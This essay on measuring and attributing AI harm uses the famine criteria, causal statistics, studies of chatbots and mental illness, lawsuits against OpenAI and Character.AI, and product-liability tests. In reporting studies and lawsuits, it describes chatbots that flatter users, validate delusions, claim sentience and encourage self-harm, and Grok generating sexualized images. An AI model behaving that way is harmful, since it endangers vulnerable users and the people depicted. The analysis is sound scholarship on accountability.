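The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a five-step scale of hunger. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization developed it in Somalia in 2004, and about twenty aid agencies and other bodies now run it together. Its highest level, famine, has three criteria:

- at least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30 per cent of children under five are acutely malnourished by their weight for height;
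- at least 2 in every 10,000 people die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

A death rate of 2 per 10,000 people a day, the IPC's threshold for famine, would kill about 7 per cent of a population in a year. Relief agencies long took 0.5 deaths per 10,000 a day as a rough normal level for poor countries and treated a doubling as an emergency. The IPC's lower phases follow similar steps, with phase 3 starting at 0.5 and phase 4 at 1. The thresholds therefore have some basis in data, but reserving the word "famine" for a rate of 2 was a convention. Critics say a famine declaration comes too late. In Somalia in 2011, many of the victims had died before the declaration. Defenders reply that the lower phases exist to prompt aid sooner.

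On 22 August 2025 the IPC announced a famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. Israel's government rejected the finding. It accused the IPC of lowering the malnutrition threshold from 30 to 15 per cent for this one report and of ignoring the death rate.

The complaint about malnutrition is weak. Surveyors in Gaza had measured the circumference of children's upper arms, which is quicker than weighing them and measuring their height, and identifies a different set of children as malnourished. The IPC's guidance already gave a threshold of 15 per cent for that method, and analysts had used it in other crises.

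The complaint about deaths has more substance. The criterion implies 200 deaths a day per million people, while Gaza's health ministry had recorded fewer than 300 deaths from malnutrition in the whole war. Without a measured death rate above the limit, the IPC's review committee relied on a rule that permits a finding of famine "with reasonable evidence" when two criteria are clearly met and experts judge that the third probably is too. The committee argued that the collapse of health services had left many deaths from hunger and disease unrecorded. That is plausible, since a ministry's list of malnutrition deaths would miss people who died at home or of infections that hunger had made fatal. But it is an inference, and weaker evidence than a survey of deaths. In December 2025, after a ceasefire had allowed in more food, the IPC found that no part of Gaza was still in famine.

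### Why the famine criteria came into use

Like the Red Cross's SIrUS criteria, the famine criteria include death rates, grew out of field data from poor countries at war, and have limits that somebody chose. Governments and aid agencies have used the famine criteria for two decades, but governments refused to adopt the SIrUS criteria.

The IPC's famine standard has a stronger scientific basis than the Red Cross's SIrUS standard for weapons. The famine limit for deaths is about four times the rough normal level, so moderate errors in the data seldom change the result. The Red Cross's limit for hospital deaths was barely above its own figure for hospital deaths from bullets. The IPC's analysts also look for agreement between several kinds of evidence, whereas a weapon met the SIrUS standard if it met a single criterion.

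A finding of famine does not identify who caused the hunger or oblige anyone to act, whereas the SIrUS criteria of 1997 could have condemned weapons that governments owned. This difference cannot fully explain why governments did not adopt the criteria, because they did not adopt the milder proposal of 1999 either.

The more important difference may be that aid agencies and donors wanted a common scale, because they had to divide limited money between crises, while few governments had asked for a stricter test of their weapons. The agencies and donors could start using a scale without a treaty, and Somalia in 2004 had no effective national government to object. Only governments could apply the SIrUS criteria, because no one else reviews their weapons.

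Governments have also resisted the famine criteria when a finding reflected badly on them. Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC in December 2024, just before a report that famine was spreading there, and Israel criticized both the method and the result in 2025. Neither could stop publication, because an international committee can review the evidence without the government's consent. Insurers, hospitals or large customers could likewise adopt a common threshold for AI harm before any legislature did, if they could get the data without depending on the companies they were judging.

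## Attributing harm to an AI system

If a chatbot's users come to harm more often than a threshold allows, a regulator still has to find out whether the chatbot caused the harm, because people who are already unwell may use it more. Lawyers and epidemiologists distinguish general causation, which is whether this kind of system can cause this kind of harm, from specific causation, which is whether it did so in a particular case. Showing both still leaves open which part of the system, or which party, was responsible.

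Some cases are difficult at only one of these stages. Nobody doubts that too much painkiller can poison a child, so the father in the pharmacy example only has to prove what happened to his own child and who was to blame. For chatbots and mental illness, even general causation is in dispute.

### The counterfactual test

The usual test of causation, which lawyers call the "but for" test, compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The pharmacy's chatbot caused the poisoning if the child would have been safe but for the wrong answer.

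The result depends on what "otherwise" means. Without a chatbot, the father might have guessed an even higher dose, but if the chatbot had given the right dose, the child would have been fine. In a defective-product case, the natural comparison is with the same product without the defect, so someone who blames a chatbot for a suicide needs to say what a safer chatbot would have done differently.

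The but-for test fails when several causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose a man asks two chatbots for a lethal dose of a drug and both tell him. If either had refused, he would still have had the answer from the other, so under the test neither counts as a cause. American courts faced this problem long ago in cases where two fires merged and burned down a house. They asked whether each fire was a "substantial factor" in the loss, and California's courts now use that phrase for causation generally. This standard avoids the absurd result that neither fire caused the loss, but it gives juries little help in deciding how much influence is substantial.

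The test is also hard to apply when the victim was already at risk. A woman with severe depression might have killed herself whether or not she had talked to a chatbot. Under an old rule, wrongdoers are liable even if the victim was unusually vulnerable, so her depression does not excuse a company that made it worse. But her family must first show that the chatbot did make it worse. American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own act, which breaks the chain of causation. They make exceptions, for example where a hospital had a duty to protect a patient.

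### The probability of causation

Nobody can observe what would have happened to one person in other circumstances, but researchers can compare groups. The relative risk, *RR*, is the risk of harm among people exposed to something divided by the risk among people who were not. If the unexposed risk is *r*, the exposed risk is *RR* × *r*, and the excess is (*RR* − 1) × *r*. Dividing the excess by the exposed risk gives the share of exposed cases that are extra, which courts and agencies have used as the probability that exposure caused any one of them:

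probability of causation = (*RR* − 1) / *RR*

| Relative risk | Probability of causation | Extra cases in every 1,000 among users |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 91 |
| 1.3 | 23% | 231 |
| 2 | 50% | 500 |
| 5 | 80% | 800 |

A claimant in a civil court normally has to show that causation was more likely than not. Under this formula, that requires a relative risk above 2. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applied this reasoning and ruled against families who had sued over a morning-sickness drug.

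With a relative risk of 1.3, about 230 of every 1,000 cases among users would not have happened without the system. Yet each claimant can show only a 23 per cent probability that the system caused their harm, so all 1,000 lose and the company pays nothing. If the relative risk were 2.1, all 1,000 could win, although about 480 of them would have come to harm anyway. A regulator doesn't face this problem, because it can act to prevent the 230 cases without knowing whose they are.

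The formula assumes that the relative risk reflects a real effect rather than some other difference between the groups, and that the claimant resembles the average person in the study. Evidence about the individual can greatly change the answer. A claimant with no other risk factors and a record of the chatbot urging him on has a stronger case than the formula indicates.

In 1988, the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised the deeper objection that the formula counts extra cases, which may be fewer than the cases in which the exposure played a part. Suppose 100 people will all have a first psychotic episode within five years, and heavy chatbot use brings each episode forward by a year. A five-year study finds 100 episodes with or without the chatbot, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, although the chatbot affected every patient.

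Something similar happens if a chatbot helps some people and harms others. Suppose 1,000 users would have attempted suicide without it. The chatbot prevents 200 of these attempts and causes 500 new ones, for a total of 1,300 attempts. The relative risk is 1.3, so the formula attributes 23 per cent of the attempts to the chatbot, but it actually caused 500 of the 1,300, or 38 per cent.

The formula therefore gives a minimum probability, and the study data alone can't show how much higher the true probability is. Courts that reject every claim with a relative risk below 2 infer too much from that number. But a claimant can't win merely by pointing out that the true probability might be higher.

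### Case reports and conversation records

Case reports give the closest view of how a chatbot might contribute to one person's illness. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had never had psychosis. After a "36-hour sleep deficit", she began asking ChatGPT whether her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him, but it also told her she was "at the edge of something". Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital.

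When doctors suspect a drug caused a reaction, they check whether the symptoms clear when the patient stops taking it and return when the patient restarts. In a case described by Pierre and colleagues, a woman's delusions cleared in hospital and came back three months later, after she had resumed using ChatGPT. By then she had also stopped her antipsychotic medicine, restarted a stimulant and lost sleep while travelling, and the second episode arose largely without encouragement from the chatbot. Pierre and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT helped to form her first delusions, but they accept that chatbots may sometimes be coincidental. In another case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

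Conversation records are better evidence than a patient's memory of what the chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. In 21.2 per cent of their messages, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56.4 per cent of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9 per cent (about seven messages).

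These records show that chatbots sometimes behave dangerously, but not how much that behavior contributes to harm. The researchers left out records without signs of delusion and had none from people who came to no harm. If chatbots claim to be sentient just as often in conversations that end well, those claims explain little of the harm. Conversations went on more than twice as long after romantic messages, but people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to send and receive them.

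*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examines 185 reports from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. Clinicians identified delusions in 102 reports and found that in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four reports described a suicide. The Human Line Project, the support group that collected the reports, also supplied some of the conversations that Moore and colleagues analysed, so the two studies are not fully independent.

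In most of the reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. This timing fits the theory that ChatGPT became more dangerous that April, when OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model overly flattering, but it may also reflect the timing of the support group's survey, which opened in August 2025 and was probably more likely to receive recent cases. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as a preliminary signal, not evidence of causation.

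### Surveys

Surveys can compare AI users with other people. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 20,847 people in spring 2025. Among those who used AI daily, 32.0 per cent had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 25.9 per cent of the rest, a ratio of 1.24. If AI caused the whole difference, the formula would attribute 19 per cent of the daily users' 688 cases to it, or about 130.

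Nobody knows whether AI use caused any of the difference. The survey measured mood and AI use at the same time, and Perlis and colleagues say the results are equally consistent with depression leading people to use AI more. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, provide independent evidence that vulnerable people are heavier users. Among 952 Americans aged 18 to 25, those at elevated risk of psychosis were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI. But of those who had tried it, 22.0 per cent of the high-risk group used it several times a day, compared with 9.9 per cent of the low-risk group. Heavy users would therefore have more psychosis than light users even if chatbots were harmless.

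What people use AI for may matter more than how often they use it. In *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, frequency of use was not associated with depressive symptoms after adjustment for other factors. Students who used AI for companionship had slightly more symptoms, while those who used it to search for information had fewer.

Following the same people over time helps to establish whether AI use or harm came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned for the second survey, and the researchers' statistical correction could not fully replace the missing answers. Participants also chose for themselves how much to use the service.

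### Randomised trials

In a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of one language model. The researchers had altered the model's internal activity so that some versions acted warm and eager for a relationship and others acted cold and formal. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

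The relationship-seeking versions increased people's sadness at parting by 6 points on a 100-point scale. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, an estimated one extra person wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. This is good evidence of general causation, since a single design feature made people more attached. But that feature had no detectable effect on their emotional health, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations and a 95 per cent interval of −0.05 to 0.05.

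Other trials also found little average harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for three weeks. Among the 183 participants, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), people given Flourish, an app built to improve well-being, reported more positive feelings after six weeks than a control group did. This result is not evidence that general-purpose chatbots are safe, because they are designed differently from Flourish.

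*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks, varying the mode of conversation and the topic. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial could compare different ways of using it but could not compare using it with not using it. Heavier users were lonelier, but participants chose how far to exceed the five minutes, so this result does not establish that heavier use made them lonelier.

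Trials of this size can't rule out rare, severe harm. Even if none of 2,028 participants had a psychotic episode, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 680. Researchers also couldn't ethically assign people with schizophrenia to a chatbot they expected to encourage delusions. The trials are reassuring about the effects of a month of moderate use on the average adult, but they provide very little evidence about people who are already ill.

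### Health records

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients at an American medical centre for mentions of AI. They found 28 patients (0.013 per cent) whose psychosis appeared to have worsened with chatbot use, 17 of whom were in their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and set off new ones in three.

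The count depends on what clinicians happened to write down, so it probably misses cases. The researchers found that the count "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of possible psychosis or mania among ChatGPT users, but this is weak support because OpenAI counted users and messages over one week, while the hospital counted patients in psychiatric care over more than three years.

A Danish study of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients identified 38 whose illness chatbots might have worsened. In Aarhus University's *New research*, the researchers warn that the study does not document a direct causal link. The OECD incident monitor's AI-generated entry on the study, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), omits that warning and states that chatbot use "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". Anyone who treats such entries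 as proven harm will include some attributions that the researchers declined to make.

Neither hospital study compared chatbot users with similar people who did not use chatbots, so neither provides a relative risk. Nobody can yet put a reliable number into the formula for psychosis or suicide. A useful study would link records of chatbot use to medical records and compare the months before and after a major model update, since an update reaches millions of people whether or not they are ill.

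Reviewers disagree about what the existing evidence shows. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that this evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or exacerbate psychosis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that chatbots may interact with existing problems, for example by encouraging delusional thinking. The second view seems better supported for people who are already ill or becoming ill, because conversation records show chatbots endorsing delusions and doctors in several countries have described patients who got worse. The evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people is much weaker, and nobody knows whether they raise or lower the suicide rate. A psychiatrist has enough reason to warn a patient with schizophrenia about chatbots, but a court would need more evidence to attribute a particular death to one.

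### The lawsuits

The best-known lawsuit is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to hold users' attention through flattery, displays of empathy and memory of earlier conversations, and that it rushed safety testing to release the model sooner. They also allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with Adam and offered to help with a note, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages but never ended the conversation. Because of that last allegation, the counterfactual test can compare ChatGPT with a version that ends such conversations.

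In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had misused it by getting around its safeguards. His earlier thoughts show that he was at risk, but not that he would have died when he did. The referrals are evidence that the safeguards partly worked. They also suggest that the system could detect the danger, which makes it harder for OpenAI to explain why the conversations continued.

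Another early case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died after long conversations on Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed his mother's claims to proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so no jury decided what had caused the deaths.

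*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports thirteen new complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October alone. Four came from the group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel, who had already filed a dozen. The group expects the new ones to join the coordinated proceeding in California. In one of these cases, Tech Justice Law (2026) attributes the death of a 15-year-old to OpenAI's negligence.

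Eight of the October complaints came from state attorneys general, and Florida had sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its products. This avoids much of the difficulty over causation, because a state can usually win a consumer-protection case by proving that a company's statements were misleading. It doesn't have to show that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

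Causation is much harder to prove in some of the private cases than in others. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a case in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off her anti-seizure medicine. Doctors know that stopping such medicine can lead to fatal seizures, so the parents mainly need to prove that she followed the schedule and died as a result. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* concerns a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He has to separate the chatbot's effect from that of an illness that can cause delusions by itself.

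### Developer, deployer and user

The Red Cross's distinction between design and use was easiest to apply to a weapon with one maker and one user. With many AI products, a developer trains the model, a deployer builds it into a service, and the public uses the service. The deployer's choices are a use of the model to the developer, but part of the design to the user. If a company instructs a general-purpose model to play a devoted girlfriend who never breaks character, a customer has no more control over that instruction than over the model's training.

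Investigators can separate these contributions by changing one thing at a time. They can send the same questions to different models, or to the same model with and without the deployer's instructions and filters. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares direct connections for software developers with the apps that ordinary people use. Safety test results for one version may not apply to the other.

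Even perfect tests may not let investigators assign a separate share of the harm to each cause. Suppose the pharmacy loaded an outdated dosing table into model A. Investigators also test the current table and a second model, B, which checks each dose against the child's weight. The invented figures below are dangerous answers per 10,000 questions.

| | Current table | Outdated table |
|---|---|---|
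| Model A | 2 | 60 |
| Model B | 2 | 5 |

Correcting the table would prevent 58 of the 60 dangerous answers (97 per cent), and changing the model would prevent 55 (92 per cent). These shares add up to far more than 100 per cent because most of the dangerous answers occurred only when both faults were present, so no calculation can divide the 60 between the pharmacy and the developer.

A regulator does not need to know who caused the harm, since it can order whichever repair is quicker. A court dividing the cost should consider what each party could see and control. The pharmacy knew which table it had loaded, while the developer may never have seen it. But the developer could have tested how its model responds to bad data, and it would bear more of the blame if other customers had already reported the problem.

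In *Raine*, OpenAI both developed and deployed ChatGPT, so the dispute is over how to divide responsibility between the company and the user. Calling a suicidal teenager's behaviour "misuse" does little to settle this, because some suicidal users will predictably try to get around the safeguards. OpenAI's figures imply that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations with ChatGPT.

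### Misuse as an effect of design

Each act of misuse depends on the user, but the rate of misuse also depends on the product. Suppose 10,000 people each ask two image editors to undress a colleague in a photograph. Editor A produces 8,000 such images and editor B produces 200. Since the users are the same, the difference of 7,800 images comes from how the editors are designed.

The maker of editor A may reply that refused customers would go elsewhere. If 30 per cent of them succeeded with another tool, a stricter design would prevent about 5,500 images instead of 7,800. As with the two fires, every maker can point to the others, and if a court accepted the excuse from each, nobody would be responsible. The reply is therefore a poor reason to excuse any maker, though it is a reason to apply the same rule to all of them.

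Misuse should count as an effect of an AI system's design when the maker could expect it and a feasible change would substantially reduce it among the same users. A percentage alone can't settle the question. If only 1 per cent of 100 million images are abusive, a million people may still be affected. Kitchen knives also injure many people, but stabbings don't count as an effect of their design, because no change would prevent them and leave a useful knife. The frequency of misuse matters mainly as evidence that the maker could expect it, and as a measure of how much a repair is worth.

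Image tools show where this test draws the line.

| Tool | Could the maker expect the misuse? | Would a feasible change reduce it? | Effect of design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| App sold for undressing people in photographs | Yes, it is the purpose | Yes, withdrawing the app | Yes |
| Chatbot on a social network that edits any photograph on request | Yes | Yes, by refusing such requests | Yes |
| Traditional photo-editing software | Yes, but it takes skill and time | Only slightly | Mostly no |
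| Downloadable image model that a stranger retrains to produce nudity | Often | Partly, by removing sexual images from the training data | Partly, and the stranger is also a maker |

Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, is an example of the second kind. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users had it alter photographs of women to remove or reduce their clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. The estimate did not establish how many of the people shown had consented. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, so Grok's makers could have expected the demand. X later restricted the feature, which suggests that restricting it was feasible. X also let users make and publish the images in the same place, unlike a separate editing program.

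Downloadable models are the hardest case because their developers can't monitor or withdraw them after release. But developers know this beforehand, so they can take more care over the training data.

### Shifting the burden of proof

The company often holds the evidence that a victim needs. For example, only OpenAI can show which version of a model answered a user on a given day, which warnings its systems raised and what its staff had learned from earlier tests. American claimants can demand such records once a lawsuit has begun. Many European courts have given claimants much less access. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is meant to improve this by letting a claimant who presents a plausible case ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.

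The directive backs this duty with presumptions. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a causal link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Another presumption covers technically complex cases, but the claimant still has to show that the defect or the link is likely. The company can rebut each presumption, so it has a reason to keep good records and produce them.

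This would work well in the pharmacy case. The father shows that his child was poisoned after he consulted the chatbot, and the company has to produce the conversation. If he misread a correct answer, the record will clear the company. If the company has deleted the record, the company rather than the child bears the consequences.

Presumptions work less well when nobody knows the missing fact. OpenAI can disclose every message a user sent and received, but no document shows whether he would have killed himself anyway. Suppose again that the relative risk is 1.3 and that 1,000 users each suffer a £100,000 loss. Under the ordinary burden of proof, the company pays nothing. If a court presumes causation and the company can't rebut it, the company pays £100 million, although it caused only about £23 million of the loss on the formula's assumptions.

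One alternative is to pay every claimant 23 per cent of their losses. The company then pays for roughly the harm it caused, but the people it injured receive too little and the others receive money for harm it did not cause. In 2006 the Dutch Supreme Court approved an award proportional to the probability of causation, in the case of a smoker with lung cancer whose employer had exposed him to asbestos. Applying such a rule to chatbots would require a reliable estimate of relative risk, which researchers do not yet have.

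Identifying the maker can be just as hard. A woman who finds fake nude pictures of herself online may have no way to tell which tool produced them. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy could not identify its manufacturer. The court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's share of the market. For image tools, it would be fairer to divide liability by each tool's share of the abusive images, because the tools, unlike the drugs, differ greatly in how readily they produce such pictures. A court could estimate those shares only if the makers had to report how often their tools receive and fulfil such requests.

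## Weighing harm against benefit

Even if a court finds that a chatbot caused a death, the company should not necessarily withdraw it, because the same chatbot may have helped other people. Hospitals keep using ambulances even though ambulance crashes kill people every year. Governments made a similar objection to the Red Cross's medical criteria, which measured wounds but left out military need. A standard for AI must also consider benefits, without allowing a company to excuse every injury by pointing to its satisfied customers.

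### Gross, net and avoidable harm

Gross harm is all the harm a system causes. Net harm is gross harm minus the harm the system prevents. Avoidable harm is the part of gross harm that a feasible safer design would have avoided. The figures below are invented and show suicide attempts per million users in a year. Each safer version would prevent as many attempts as the present one does.

| System | Caused (gross harm) | Prevented | Net harm | Caused by a safer version | Avoidable harm |
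|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling chatbot | 100 | 140 | −40 | 90 | 10 |
| Companion app | 60 | 10 | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| General assistant | 30 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 26 |

The counselling chatbot is the worst of the three by gross harm, the companion app by net harm and the general assistant by avoidable harm. A health ministry deciding which product to allow would look at net harm and worry most about the companion app. A regulator with time to order only one repair should start with the general assistant. Gross harm still matters to the 100 people whom the counselling chatbot drove to attempt suicide, because the attempts it prevented were other people's.

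A version that causes less harm may also do less good. If the counselling chatbot refused to discuss suicide at all, it might cause only 40 attempts but prevent only 50. Net harm would rise from −40 to −10, so users as a whole would be less safe.

The three measures need different evidence. Investigators have to examine individual cases to estimate gross harm, test two designs on similar users to estimate avoidable harm, and compare users with non-users to estimate net harm. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* describes a trial of a therapy app in which 37 per cent of the 322 users reported an adverse event, such as an injury, anxiety or stress at work. The rate was 38 per cent among the 209 people in the control group.

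### The risk-utility test

American courts use the risk-utility test to decide whether a product's design is defective. In most states it works roughly as follows:

1. The claimant identifies the feature that caused the injury and a reasonable alternative design that was feasible when the company sold the product.
2. The jury considers how likely and how serious such injuries were, and how far the alternative would have reduced them.
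3. The jury weighs that reduction against what the alternative would have cost in money, usefulness or new dangers.
4. If leaving out the alternative made the product unreasonably dangerous, the design is defective.

The jury compares two designs of the same product, so the value of the product as a whole hardly matters. A carmaker cannot defend a badly placed fuel tank by pointing out that people need cars. If a plaintiff claimed that ChatGPT should have ended a conversation with a suicidal teenager, OpenAI could not defend itself by citing everyone who uses ChatGPT to write software. Only the benefits lost by ending such conversations would count.

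California's version of the risk-benefit test is harder on companies. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about an injured high-lift loader operator, the claimant only has to show that the design caused the injury. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This could matter a great deal in the lawsuits against OpenAI, many of which are in California.

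For therapy chatbots, one possible alternative is an older design that gives only scripted answers. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* compared two versions of the chatbot Woebot, one with generative AI and one without, among 160 American adults. Most measures of the users' experience were similar, although the generative version was better at recognizing what users said and responding with empathy (98 per cent accuracy, compared with 69). If scripted chatbots treat depression equally well, a claimant could argue that any harm from improvised answers is avoidable. But this trial lasted only two weeks, which is too short to establish that they do.

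### Benefit-risk assessment

Regulators of medicines weigh a product before anyone can sell it, and the maker has to supply the evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works through these questions for a new drug:

1. How serious is the condition, and what happens to patients without treatment?
2. What other treatments exist, and where do they fall short?
3. How large is the drug's benefit, how many patients get it, how long does it last and how strong is the evidence?
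4. How severe, frequent and reversible are the harms, and could warnings, screening or monitoring reduce them?
5. Do the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended patients, and under what conditions?

The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab shows how these questions can change a verdict. The FDA approved it in November 2004, after a trial in which it cut relapses by about two-thirds. Three months later the makers suspended sales because a few patients had developed a brain infection that is often fatal. Researchers estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over 18 months. Patients pleaded for the drug at a public hearing, and in 2006 the FDA allowed the same drug back on the market, with compulsory registration and monitoring to control who took it and watch for the infection. A blood test developed later identifies the patients at greatest risk.

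EU law requires makers of medical devices to reduce risks as far as possible, and accepts the remaining risks only if the benefits to patients outweigh them. The EU AI Act has no equivalent test for AI in general. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage the risks but won't have to show that the systems do any good, so the same duties will apply to a useless system as to a valuable one with the same risks.

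### Comparison with the Red Cross review

The three-step weapons review that the Red Cross proposed in 1999 likewise weighed harmful effects against usefulness.

| | Risk-utility test | Medicines and devices | Red Cross, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | After an injury | Before sale, and again if new risks appear | Before a state adopts a weapon |
| Main comparison | A safer design of the same product | Existing treatments, or none | Other lawful means to the same end |
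| Who supplies the evidence | Claimant and company | Maker | The state |
| Who decides | Jury or judge | Regulator | The state |

All three methods consider alternatives, but not the same ones. A jury would ask whether a therapy chatbot could have been built more safely, while a medicines regulator would ask whether patients have anything better. A reviewer following the Red Cross would ask whether a telephone helpline could do the same job without the harm. A thorough review of an AI system should ask all three questions, because even the safest possible chatbot can be worse than a helpline.

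The methods also differ in who benefits and who is harmed. A patient who takes a drug gets its benefits and bears its risks. A weapon benefits the army that fires it and injures the other side, so a state reviewing its own weapon weighs its own advantage against harm to others. Many AI systems are closer to the weapon in this respect. For example, a recruitment tool saves an employer money, while applicants bear the consequences of its mistakes.

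### A therapy chatbot in numbers

Suppose a mental-health chatbot has a million users a year. It slightly eases depression in 200,000 of them, but 20 people die by suicide who would otherwise have lived. A safer design would pass dangerous conversations to human staff. This would deter some users, so it would help only 180,000 people, but it would cause only 5 deaths.

To compare the designs, someone has to decide how many cases of mild relief would offset one death. Call this number *w*. The value of a design, measured in cases of mild relief, is then

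value = people helped − *w* × deaths

Health economists would derive *w* from years of healthy life. Suppose mild relief improves a person's quality of life by 5 per cent for three months. That is a gain of 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 healthy years. If each death takes away 50 healthy years, *w* is 50 / 0.0125 = 4,000. The table shows how the result changes with the duration of the relief, and how it changes if a death gets ten times the weight.

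| Assumption | *w* | Current design | Safer design | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief lasts a year | 1,000 | 180,000 | 175,000 | Current design, narrowly |
| Relief lasts three months | 4,000 | 120,000 | 160,000 | Safer design |
| Relief lasts one month | 12,000 | −40,000 | 120,000 | Safer design; the current one is worse than nothing |
| Three months, with ten times the weight on a death | 40,000 | −600,000 | −20,000 | Neither |

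If no safer design existed, the current one would be better than nothing for any *w* below 10,000. Once a safer design is available, the current one is the best choice only if *w* is below about 1,330, the 20,000 people who would lose their relief divided by the 15 deaths avoided. A chatbot can therefore become unacceptable because engineers have found a better design, even though its own effects haven't changed.

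Looking only at net harm would hide this. If both designs also prevented 25 suicides, the current one would prevent five more deaths than it caused and would pass at any weight, even though 15 of the deaths it caused were avoidable.

### The trial of Kai

We can judge how realistic these numbers are by comparing them with the results of a trial reported in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026). The trial tested Kai, a therapy chatbot that people use through ordinary messaging apps. It randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to 12 weeks of Kai, group therapy or a waiting list. The table shows how Kai's users differed from the other groups at the end of treatment, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

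| Outcome | Compared with group therapy | Compared with waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (scale of 0 to 21) | 2.17 points lower (1.67 to 2.67) | 2.15 points lower (1.65 to 2.65) |
| Depression (scale of 0 to 27) | No significant difference | 1.99 points lower (1.35 to 2.63) |
| Well-being (scale of 0 to 100) | 5.72 points higher (2.71 to 8.73) | 9.16 points higher (6.14 to 12.18) |
| Post-traumatic stress | No significant difference | No significant difference |

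ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports no serious adverse events. Distress rose briefly in 4 of the 336 students assigned to the AI agent, Kai, and 5 of the 331 assigned to group therapy.

A second paper by the team, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (2026), appears to describe the same trial with 977 students. Its scores from before and after treatment make the result less impressive. Average anxiety fell by 0.9 points among Kai's users and rose by about 1.2 points in each of the other groups, so more than half of the difference came from other students getting worse. Kai may have protected its users during a stressful period. But group therapy, in groups of about 20, did no better against anxiety than a waiting list, so Kai's advantage over it is weak evidence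 that Kai can replace a therapist.

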